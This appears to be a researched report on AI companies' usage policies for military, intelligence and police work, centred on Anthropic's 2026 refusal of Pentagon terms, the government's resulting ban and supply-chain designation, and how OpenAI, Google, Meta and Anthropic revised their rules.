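# Do restrictive usage policies put safety-focused AI labs at a commercial and political disadvantage?

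## What do usage policies restrict, and how could refusing a customer hurt a lab?

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, lists what a company's customers may and may not do with its AI models. Some of the bans repeat criminal law, but others forbid things that an army, a spy agency or a police force could legally do, so a company that enforces them may have to refuse a lawful government request.

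In February 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, refused to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic is a safety-focused lab in the sense that it presents reducing the risks of AI as central to its purpose, whether or not its conduct matches. The question is whether rules like these leave such a lab worse off than competitors with looser ones.

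### Where a limit can sit

A limit on use can sit in the public policy, in a contract with one customer, or in the model itself.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone by default, but it allows the company to write different restrictions into a government contract if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately address the possible harm. Anthropic has done so for selected agencies, which may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns. The December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* kept every other ban in place for those agencies, including the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship and the design or use of weapons.

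The Pentagon's contracts appear to have allowed more than that page suggests. During the dispute, Anthropic said it was proud to have supported frontline troops with operational planning and cyber operations. The procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites Washington Post reporting that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran. By then the company was objecting to only two uses.

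Model safeguards are the training or separate filtering software that makes a model decline a task. They do not take the contract into account, so a model can decline work that the contract allows. Suppose an analyst with a security clearance, at an agency with a foreign-intelligence exception, asks Claude to summarise a document marked secret. The contract permits this, but a standard model may still decline because the text of the request looks much like one from someone handling a leak. Customers evidently ran into this problem, since Anthropic used feedback from national security agencies to build its Claude Gov models for them, and advertised that these "refuse less when engaging with classified information".

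Models seem to refuse few military questions overall. On *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of such questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined six, or 1.1%, and the Chinese model Qwen 3 Next 80B declined nine, or 1.7%. But the refusals clustered in high-stakes questions where an army most needs an answer, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must handle detainees. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

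A model may also comply with a request that the contract forbids. A contract may ban mass surveillance, for example, but a request to match names against addresses looks the same whether it serves one warrant or mass surveillance. Tillipman points to a harder case, in which the supplier's safeguards block something the contract permits. In her view, it is unresolved whether the contract or the safeguards prevail.

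### How governments buy models, and what "any lawful use" changes

The Pentagon buys some models directly. In July 2025 it made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic's award was a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million, known in procurement law as an "other transaction". Such agreements are not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main contracting rules, or by the statute that gives ordinary contractors a way to pursue disputes. Tillipman explains that a supplier therefore has whatever remedies it negotiated.

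Other sales go through intermediaries. Since November 2024, the data company Palantir and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services have supplied Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* points out that Palantir is also the main route by which Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence. In these arrangements, the government's contract is with the intermediary, and the developer's limits depend on a separate commercial agreement that the government may not have signed. Buying through an intermediary can also limit what the government learns about a model. Pentagon guidance of October 2026, described in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), notes that contractors closer to the original developer can generally supply more information.

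Civilian agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared catalogues and negotiates government-wide deals. A developer can therefore sell to the government through several channels at once, and a dispute over one contract can end its access to all of them.

An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's usage policy prohibits. According to Rosen, the Trump administration had accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it made the July 2025 award. Then, in a January 9, 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman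 reads that phrase as covering safeguards inside the model as well as contract terms.

Illegal uses stay illegal under such a term, but in practice it lets the government act on its own reading of what is legal at the moment of use. A supplier that disagrees can pursue a dispute, though Tillipman notes that the outcome may come months or years after the use it objected to.

The Pentagon's stated reason for this was that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions, as its spokesperson Sean Parnell argued in remarks quoted in The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic*. He also said the Pentagon had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic replied that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military. Both sides were bargaining in public, so neither statement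 is neutral evidence. Taken at face value, though, the statements show a large disagreement about who should hold the veto and very little about what the Pentagon planned to do with Claude.

The Pentagon's position also reflects a more practical worry that a supplier might switch off or alter a system in the middle of an operation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, orders national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders them to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct at odds with the memorandum's policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Much depends on how officials write these requirements into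 contracts, and Tillipman said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) that she was still waiting to see what a clause would look like.

The civilian rules ended up milder. In March 2026, GSA proposed that an AI system "must not refuse" a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies, although suppliers would not have had to retrain their models. The same draft gave agencies a licence for any lawful government purpose, but GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that it overrides a supplier's own policies and terms of service where they conflict with it. But the clause mainly protects government data, so a supplier's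 ban on surveillance, for example, would seem to survive unless it conflicts with a specific requirement. K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) adds that the clause applies only when the government is buying the AI, so it generally does not cover a contractor that only uses a model internally.

### What the two restrictions cover

Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions lines up with something that US law simply forbids.

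For weapons, the usual reference is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. This is also what people usually mean by "fully autonomous". A person monitors an operator-supervised weapon and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

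The same machine can move between these categories. The defense company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to strike. The capability is not new. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys enemy radar, arguably met the Pentagon's definition in the early 1990s.

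The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase US diplomats have described as deliberately vague. Rosen stresses that the directive is internal policy, not statute. The Pentagon can rewrite it, and Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. So a fully autonomous weapon could be lawful if it passed the required reviews and its use complied with the law of war. Anthropic objects partly on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons.

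Mass domestic surveillance has no comparable official definition. In the dispute it roughly means collecting or analysing information about Americans in bulk, rather than investigating particular suspects. The Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes restrict some of this, but agencies can still buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant, and a capable model makes it far easier to combine such records into profiles. When OpenAI and the Pentagon revised their own agreement in March 2026, they added wording to cover data from brokers, which suggests that the earlier references to existing law did not clearly cover it. The revised text forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. Tillipman objects that this may not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. Rosen observes that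 neither company's restrictions cover surveillance of foreigners.

### Losing a sale and being punished

The most obvious loss from refusing a customer is the contract. Anthropic's direct agreement was capped at $200 million, so the revenue at stake was probably smaller. The customer then buys from a rival, which also gains experience on classified networks and users who grow accustomed to its product. Those gains may matter more than the first contract's price. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

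A lab that stops working with the Pentagon may also lose influence. Altman said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice, though not to its views on whether particular military actions were good ideas. Without that working relationship, a lab has less chance to give even technical advice, and officials who resent its refusal may be less receptive when it lobbies on AI regulation.

All of this can happen simply because a customer is free to choose another supplier. A government punishes a company when it instead uses its other powers to damage the company's business with third parties. One such power is a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which lets an agency exclude the supplier from contracts and subcontracts. The measures against Anthropic went further. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District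 of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin described a ban on defense contractors doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military". Rosen notes that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or invited new bids. Lin had made the same point in a March ruling quoted by Fortune (2026), writing that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude".

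Punishing a lab also affects customers who have no stake in the dispute. A manufacturer with one military contract has to consider whether using Claude in its accounts department puts that contract at risk. According to PPC Land, Lin found that the blacklisting led to the cancellation of three trade deals and that other potential partners delayed talks.

How much a restrictive policy hurts a lab in the long run depends on whether the harm comes from lost sales or from punishment. Lost sales are a continuing cost of the policy, and no court is likely to make an agency buy a product on terms it dislikes. The harm from punishment depends on who holds office, what judges allow and whether the next company to refuse gets the same treatment. If punishment did most of the harm to Anthropic, the same policy could do fairly little harm under another administration. A victory in court would help much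 less if most of the harm came from lost sales. The two can overlap. In his June memorandum, Trump tells agencies to drop a company even as a subcontractor, which is partly a buyer's preference and partly a sanction.

Refusing a customer may also help a lab. A lab that refuses at its own expense shows credibly that it will enforce its policy, which may win users' trust, attract staff who care about such limits and bring public support. There were early signs of all three. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to stand with Anthropic. OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, reopened its agreement within days because of a backlash. None of this is revenue, and some business customers may instead conclude that a supplier willing to refuse the Pentagon could one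 day refuse them.

### Growth does not settle the question

The cost of a refusal is the difference between what happened to the lab and what would have happened without the dispute, so the lab's accounts alone can't show it. In an invented example, a lab's revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in the year it refuses a government. If it would otherwise have reached $33 billion, the refusal cost it $3 billion, even though its revenue tripled. If it would otherwise have reached $28 billion, the publicity earned it $2 billion.

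Nobody can observe what a lab would have earned if it had not refused a customer, and the obvious substitutes are poor. Rivals' sales are not a clean comparison because rivals release different models at different times and the dispute affected their sales too. A list of cancelled deals omits customers who never approached the lab. A lab with more demand than it can serve will also sell the computing capacity it had set aside for the Pentagon to someone else, so losing the contract may barely reduce that year's revenue, but the lab may still lose its position in the next round of bidding.

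Much of the evidence also comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic had to show that it was suffering irreparable harm to win an emergency court order, which gave it a reason to estimate the damage high. It also has to persuade investors that the business is sound to sell shares, which gives it a reason to play the damage down. The Pentagon, as the defendant, had reason to argue that the harm was small.

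## How have the labs' rules on military and surveillance use changed?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each dropped a written ban on some kind of military or intelligence work, or made exceptions to one. These changes came before the Pentagon first asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised their public policies again, mostly to add detail and approval requirements. Both can still agree to looser terms with a government customer.

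| When | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Bans using its services to "develop or use weapons", with no general ban on military work |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Bans "battlefield management applications" and most police use, with no exception for governments | Keeps those bans but may "tailor use restrictions" in government contracts |
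| November 2024 | Meta | Licence bans "military, warfare" and "espionage" uses of its Llama models | Same wording, with an exemption for US defense agencies and their contractors |
| February 2025 | Google | Rules out weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Promises oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Bans "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", with listed exceptions | Bans particular police uses, such as tracking and biometric monitoring |
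| November 2026 | Anthropic | 2024 text bans designing or distributing weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm" | Also bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Requires approval for "national security or intelligence purposes" | Requires approval for law enforcement as well |

### Google and OpenAI removed their bans

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the same announcement that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud-computing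 contract worth up to $9 billion.

Google deleted the list on February 4, 2025. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, described a global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. They gave no separate reason for dropping the pledges on weapons and surveillance.

Google's old list excluded whole categories, including weapons, so Google would not build a missile guidance system even if it complied with every treaty. The 2025 principles refer to international law and human rights, and a lawful weapon can satisfy them. On a plain reading, this comes close to "any lawful use", except that Google keeps the right to judge what the law permits. Google has separate rules for users of its generative AI products. The December 2024 version banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent but had no general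 ban on military use.

OpenAI's change was harder to notice. Until January 10, 2024, it banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" separately, and its rewrite kept only a version of the weapons ban. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the revision as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and doesn't mention the military. Sam Biddle of The Intercept spotted the deletion and reported it two days after the change. OpenAI then told reporters that some national security uses fitted its mission, and that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The following week Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, said many people had read the old text as a blanket ban that ruled out uses they would approve of.

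OpenAI first presented the change as a matter of wording, but within days it was defending the change as substantive. Both could be true. Read literally, a ban on "military and warfare" covers an army hospital's paperwork as well as an air strike. But if OpenAI had only wanted clarity, it could have written an exception for hospitals, and the DARPA project suggests that it wanted defense work.

Later versions replaced the ban with an approval requirement. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* printed in October 2025 bars national security and intelligence uses that the company has not reviewed and approved. A November copy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in national security or law enforcement without human review. The version in force since November 20, 2026 extends the approval rule to police. OpenAI still bans "weapons development,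 procurement, or use", but it may grant a specific partner an exception to the policy's restrictions. The fairly strict rules for ordinary customers therefore may not apply to an approved agency, whose limits depend on its agreement with OpenAI.

OpenAI set out the standard for those approvals in July 2026. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the company's new principles as consistent with the limits it announced with its Pentagon agreement earlier that year, but the new wording on weapons looks looser. The earlier limits ruled out using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The July principles rule out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". A person need not approve each action if people have made informed decisions about matters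 such as the type of target, the area and the time limit. A drone that an officer sends to hunt for radar stations in a set area for two hours could pass that test, though the Pentagon's own directive could still class it as an autonomous weapon.

OpenAI also says that targeting work is "not categorically disallowed", though it calls for closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the process. It does not rule out offensive operations either, arguing that the line between offense and defense depends on purpose and context.

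The surveillance rule leaves a similar gap. OpenAI says it will not support "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis within a country, which seems to leave room for bulk surveillance that a statute authorises and partly limits. In a statement published by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance among examples of illegal activity. If the company bans only surveillance that is already illegal, its rule adds little to the law. Anthropic objected to surveillance that the law does not yet stop. But OpenAI's principles go further in places, such as by opposing the use of inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage identifiable people.

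### Meta and Anthropic kept their bans and added exceptions

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. Meta banned military use in the licence but had no technical means of enforcing the ban once someone had a copy. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised.

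Three days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defense and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. He argued that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones and that their wide use would serve US security. Meta later extended the exemption to several US allies. The ban still applied to everyone else, and Meta repeated it in the Llama 4 licence in April 2025.

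The Reuters report probably had little to do with Meta's decision to grant the exemption, even though the Chinese army was apparently ignoring a rule that the American army had to obey. Three days is very little time to line up more than a dozen partners. The report may have affected when Meta made its announcement.

Anthropic started with stricter rules than any other lab here. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had no exception for governments. It barred predictive policing and facial recognition, and it allowed US police to use its models only for back-office work, searching for missing persons, and other applications that did not impair civil liberties.

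The version that took effect on June 6, 2024 loosened some of these rules and tightened others. Anthropic added the clause on government contracts and stopped limiting the permitted police uses to US forces. It also moved the bans on facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management from a list that applied only to businesses to one that covered every user. Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy* announced new bans on inferring race or religion from biometric data, on emotion recognition for purposes such as interrogation, and on identifying material for a government to censor.

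The 2023 policy forbade customers to design, distribute or "utilize" weapons, and the 2024 policy left out "utilize". The deletion was probably less important than it looks, because when Anthropic announced its first exceptions for intelligence agencies that month, it still listed "the design or use of weapons" among the bans those agencies had to obey.

Anthropic wanted the exceptions to allow uses such as early warning of military activity, which it said could open "a window for diplomacy". It presented the exceptions as a way to serve governments' missions responsibly, in the same post that advertised Claude on Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence community. The list of bans it kept did not name domestic surveillance at first. Anthropic added it in a later version of its help page, which also explained how the company decides which agencies qualify. The criteria include how willing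 an agency is to keep talking to Anthropic and how much independent oversight it faces, and they leave the company a lot of discretion.

The help page was a poor guide to what the Pentagon, Anthropic's most important government customer, could do. It limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's risk framework. Read literally, the exceptions did not cover Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025 under the next, stricter tier. The Pentagon's terms were in a separate document. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit, the department used Claude Gov under a usage policy with a "government-specific addendum" that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, "among other things". The last phrase implies that the Pentagon had accepted more than two restrictions when it began using the models. The brief is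 one party's account, written to show that the government had once been content with terms it later called dangerous.

### What Anthropic refused to let police agencies do in 2025

Anthropic rewrote its rules on police work in a policy that took effect on September 15, 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) says that the old list of exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses were permitted, and that the revision "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may have been the company's intention, but the default did change. The 2024 policy banned all official police use except what it listed, while the 2025 policy bans only the uses it lists, including a catch-all for police applications that impair civil liberties. A police use that nobody had anticipated would therefore have been banned under the 2024 policy but may be allowed under the 2025 one.

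Two days after the policy took effect, Semafor reported that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement. Its limits affected agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the work included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials told Semafor anonymously that they worried Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons and relying on vague terms. Semafor also noted that Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work through Amazon's cloud, so an agency could not always switch to a rival.

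The archived policies contradict part of the officials' complaint. Anthropic had banned covert tracking, facial recognition and most other police uses since at least September 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so it did not invent these limits to obstruct Trump's immigration policy. It is unclear whether Anthropic applied them evenly, because it chooses which agencies get exceptions and has not published a list of the requests it has granted and refused. The officials also had a fair point about vagueness, since Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" clearly enough for an investigator to know when a lawful inquiry became a forbidden one.

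The current policy is more precise. Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has banned the use of Claude to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or detain. It also bans tracking people without their consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". The ban on analyzing previously collected data seems to cover the location records that agencies buy from commercial brokers, although Anthropic has not said it meant to include them. Police may still use Claude for legal research.

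The weapons section has also grown, and now covers software for targeting and fire control and the fitting of weapons to drones. An arms manufacturer can still be a customer, since Anthropic states that its rules exclude no industry and apply only to how people use Claude. The clause on government contracts is word for word the same as in 2024.

Anthropic described most of the changes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) as clarifications, and said it had drawn on misuse it had observed over the past year in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. A company's summary of its own changes can omit a good deal, as OpenAI's changelog did in 2024, but an omitted change does not necessarily loosen the rules. In its 2025 revision, Anthropic did not highlight a change that made its weapons ban more specific, according to the news report *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous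 AI landscape*.

### Did pressure drive the changes?

Official threats do not explain the first four changes well. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules under Biden, and Meta announced its exemption on November 4, 2024, the day before the election that returned Trump to office. Google's case is less clear. It dropped its pledges two weeks after Trump's inauguration, and in the same week it told staff it would end its diversity hiring targets, partly because of Trump's orders to federal contractors. Google may have been adjusting to the new administration without being asked, but that is an inference from the timing. No public evidence shows an official demanding that Google drop its weapons pledge.

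The prospect of government work fits well as an explanation for the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less well for those at Meta and Google. OpenAI already had a Pentagon project under way when it removed its ban, and Anthropic announced its exceptions together with a product for intelligence agencies. Meta gives Llama away, so it had no licence fees to gain from the Pentagon, though it did have an interest in making Llama the model that contractors build on. Google had sold cloud services to the Pentagon for years with its pledge in place, so deleting the pledge could only open up work closer to weapons or surveillance.

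Better technology also explains some of the changes. Google wrote its 2018 principles after a dispute about software that analysed drone footage and had a fairly direct link to air strikes. By 2024, language models could summarise reports, translate intercepted messages and write code, tasks that are useful in any large bureaucracy. A general ban on military use therefore excluded a much larger amount of harmless work than it would have a few years earlier. This explains why OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" and why Anthropic made its first exceptions, which were for analysing intelligence. It doesn't explain why Google dropped its pledge about weapons, because Google could have sold the Pentagon a better translation tool without doing so.

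It is harder to tell how much rivals' moves influenced each company. Once OpenAI had dropped its ban, the next company to do so could expect less criticism, and a company that kept one risked being alone. The order of events fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with four companies reacting separately to the same news about China and the war in Ukraine, and to improvements in their own models. Meta and Google publicly cited competition between countries, not the actions of other American labs, but a company is unlikely to admit that it loosened its ethics rules to keep up with a competitor.

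The companies mostly cite national security to explain the changes. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that he believed it was of "existential importance" for the United States and other democracies to defend themselves with AI. He published this during the dispute, when he had a strong incentive to sound patriotic. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of its motives. It sought classified work early, which is consistent with both that belief and a wish for revenue, but it then turned down surveillance work that agencies wanted. A company interested only in sales would probably have accepted. In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI attributes its "evolution" on national security to changes in "AI capabilities, safeguards, and the global threat environment", a list that omits commercial motives.

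Probably no single explanation covers all four companies. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have changed their rules mainly because their models had become more useful and they saw a prospect of government work. A sincere belief that democracies should have the technology also seems to have been a main reason, at least at Anthropic. Meta's exemption was most likely an attempt to establish Llama against Chinese open models. Google's change is the least well explained, and political accommodation is a more plausible motive there than at the other three.

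The companies began loosening their rules without being threatened. If they gave up bans because the work was attractive, then keeping a ban was already a disadvantage in 2024, when no official was punishing anyone for it. The disadvantage may have been small at first. Even the Pentagon awards of July 2025, which came after all four changes, were capped at $200 million each, and Google's parent company had taken in about $350 billion the year before. The companies may have cared more about later contracts, or about standing with the government, than about the first awards.

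The first direct pressure on record came in September 2025, when, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" during negotiations over GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Anthropic says it was willing to modify its restrictions as long as the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance stayed. The earlier addendum had contained others, so the company was evidently prepared to give some of them up. This is the clearest case of a lab relaxing its terms because a customer demanded it, and it came about five months before Hegseth threatened any penalty. When he did so in February 2026, Anthropic made no concession on the two restrictions.

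Public criticism has pushed the other way, toward tighter rules. OpenAI added surveillance limits to its Pentagon agreement after a backlash in March 2026. It later added its national security principles to its general policy and required police customers to seek approval. OpenAI describes these later changes as ways to clarify how governments can use its models, so linking them to the backlash is an inference, though a reasonable one.

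Anthropic made its own rules more detailed after the government punished it. This may have lost it little revenue, because by November 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using its products and it had little military business left. The contract clause, which did not change, also still lets Anthropic negotiate different terms if the Pentagon comes back.

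## What did the US government do to Anthropic after it refused, and why?

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. Over the next eight days, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its staff and contractors 180 days to remove Claude. Officials argued that a supplier must not be able to veto lawful military decisions. In their paperwork, they also objected to how publicly Anthropic had argued its case.

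### From satisfied customer to ultimatum

Until autumn 2025 the Pentagon seems to have been happy with Claude. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 it approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. The award worth up to $200 million followed in July. In August, GSA agreed to make Claude available to Congress, the courts and civilian agencies. The two restrictions were in force throughout. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her August 2026 order, and neither side disputes it.

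After the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" that autumn, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, spent three months trading polite emails and draft contract language. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon could seek an exception to one of the two restrictions, but would have to call the company for permission in real time. Anthropic may well have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later cited it as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role.

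Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 9 made a compromise harder. Besides demanding "any lawful use" terms, he told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war", and wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Anthropic was asking for an exception partly because its models were not reliable enough, and Hegseth had just told his department to accept that risk.

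The quarrel also became public in January. Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. News reports based on unnamed sources described the negotiations and quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in the press in their emails.

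In February, Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the US intervention in Venezuela. Anthropic's reaction to the use of Claude in an operation angered the Pentagon. The operation was probably this one, although the court papers do not name it. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with one of the Pentagon's software vendors. The papers don't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not point to any attempt to stop the use, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Still, an official who hears second-hand that a supplier has been asking about a military operation might reasonably wonder what the supplier would do next time.

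Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, after the Pentagon asked for a decision. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that his other suppliers had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

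Amodei refused two days later, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. He was right, but they still made sense as bargaining threats because either would have hurt Anthropic badly.

### Trump's order and the removal of Claude

On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He posted the order on social media at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, and gave agencies that relied on the technology, like the Pentagon, six months to stop using it. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth announced the designation shortly after 5 p.m., according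 to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the department's formal determination that Anthropic was a threat to national security. Anthropic received notice on March 4 under two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Michael was still trying to close a deal, and that same morning he had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, telling him "I think we are very close here".

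Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered on March 5 to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had attacked OpenAI and suggested that Anthropic was suffering for not flattering Trump. The Pentagon cancelled its two-year agreement with Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief information officer told the whole department to remove the company's products within 180 days, in a memo that Lin dates to March 5 and Anthropic's brief dates to March 6.

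Removing Claude was slow. On March 17 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The 180 days ran out at the start of September, but on September 11 the department was still preparing to move the last classified work off Anthropic's tools by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

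On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. The South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), summarising the BBC's story, attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. A week later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir runs Maven and depends on the Pentagon as a customer, so Sankar had good reason to play down any disruption.

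The slow removal supports part of the Pentagon's case, because it shows how dependent the military had become on one supplier. But it also makes the claim of an emergency hard to believe, because Hegseth invoked an "urgent national security interest" to skip the 30 days' notice that Section 4713 normally requires, then left the supposedly dangerous product in use for about seven months during a war.

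### What contractors could still do

Hegseth's post went far beyond what either statute allows and was much broader than the formal designations. Read literally, the post might have ended Anthropic as a business, because Google and Amazon, which each own more than a tenth of the company and supply much of its computing power, are Pentagon contractors.

| Activity | Under Hegseth's post | Under the formal designations |
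|---|---|---|
| A contractor uses Claude on work for the Pentagon | Banned | Banned |
| The same contractor uses Claude for its civilian customers | Banned | Allowed |
| A cloud company with Pentagon contracts rents computers to Anthropic | Banned | Allowed |
| A company with no military business uses Claude | Allowed | Allowed |

Congress wrote the law behind Section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign adversaries would tamper with military technology. The statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or military command. It does not apply to equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018, when it was worried about the Russian software firm Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. That statute covers software and IT services more broadly, and lets the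 Pentagon bar a supplier from contracts and subcontracts. Neither statute lets the Pentagon tell contractors whom to deal with in their other business.

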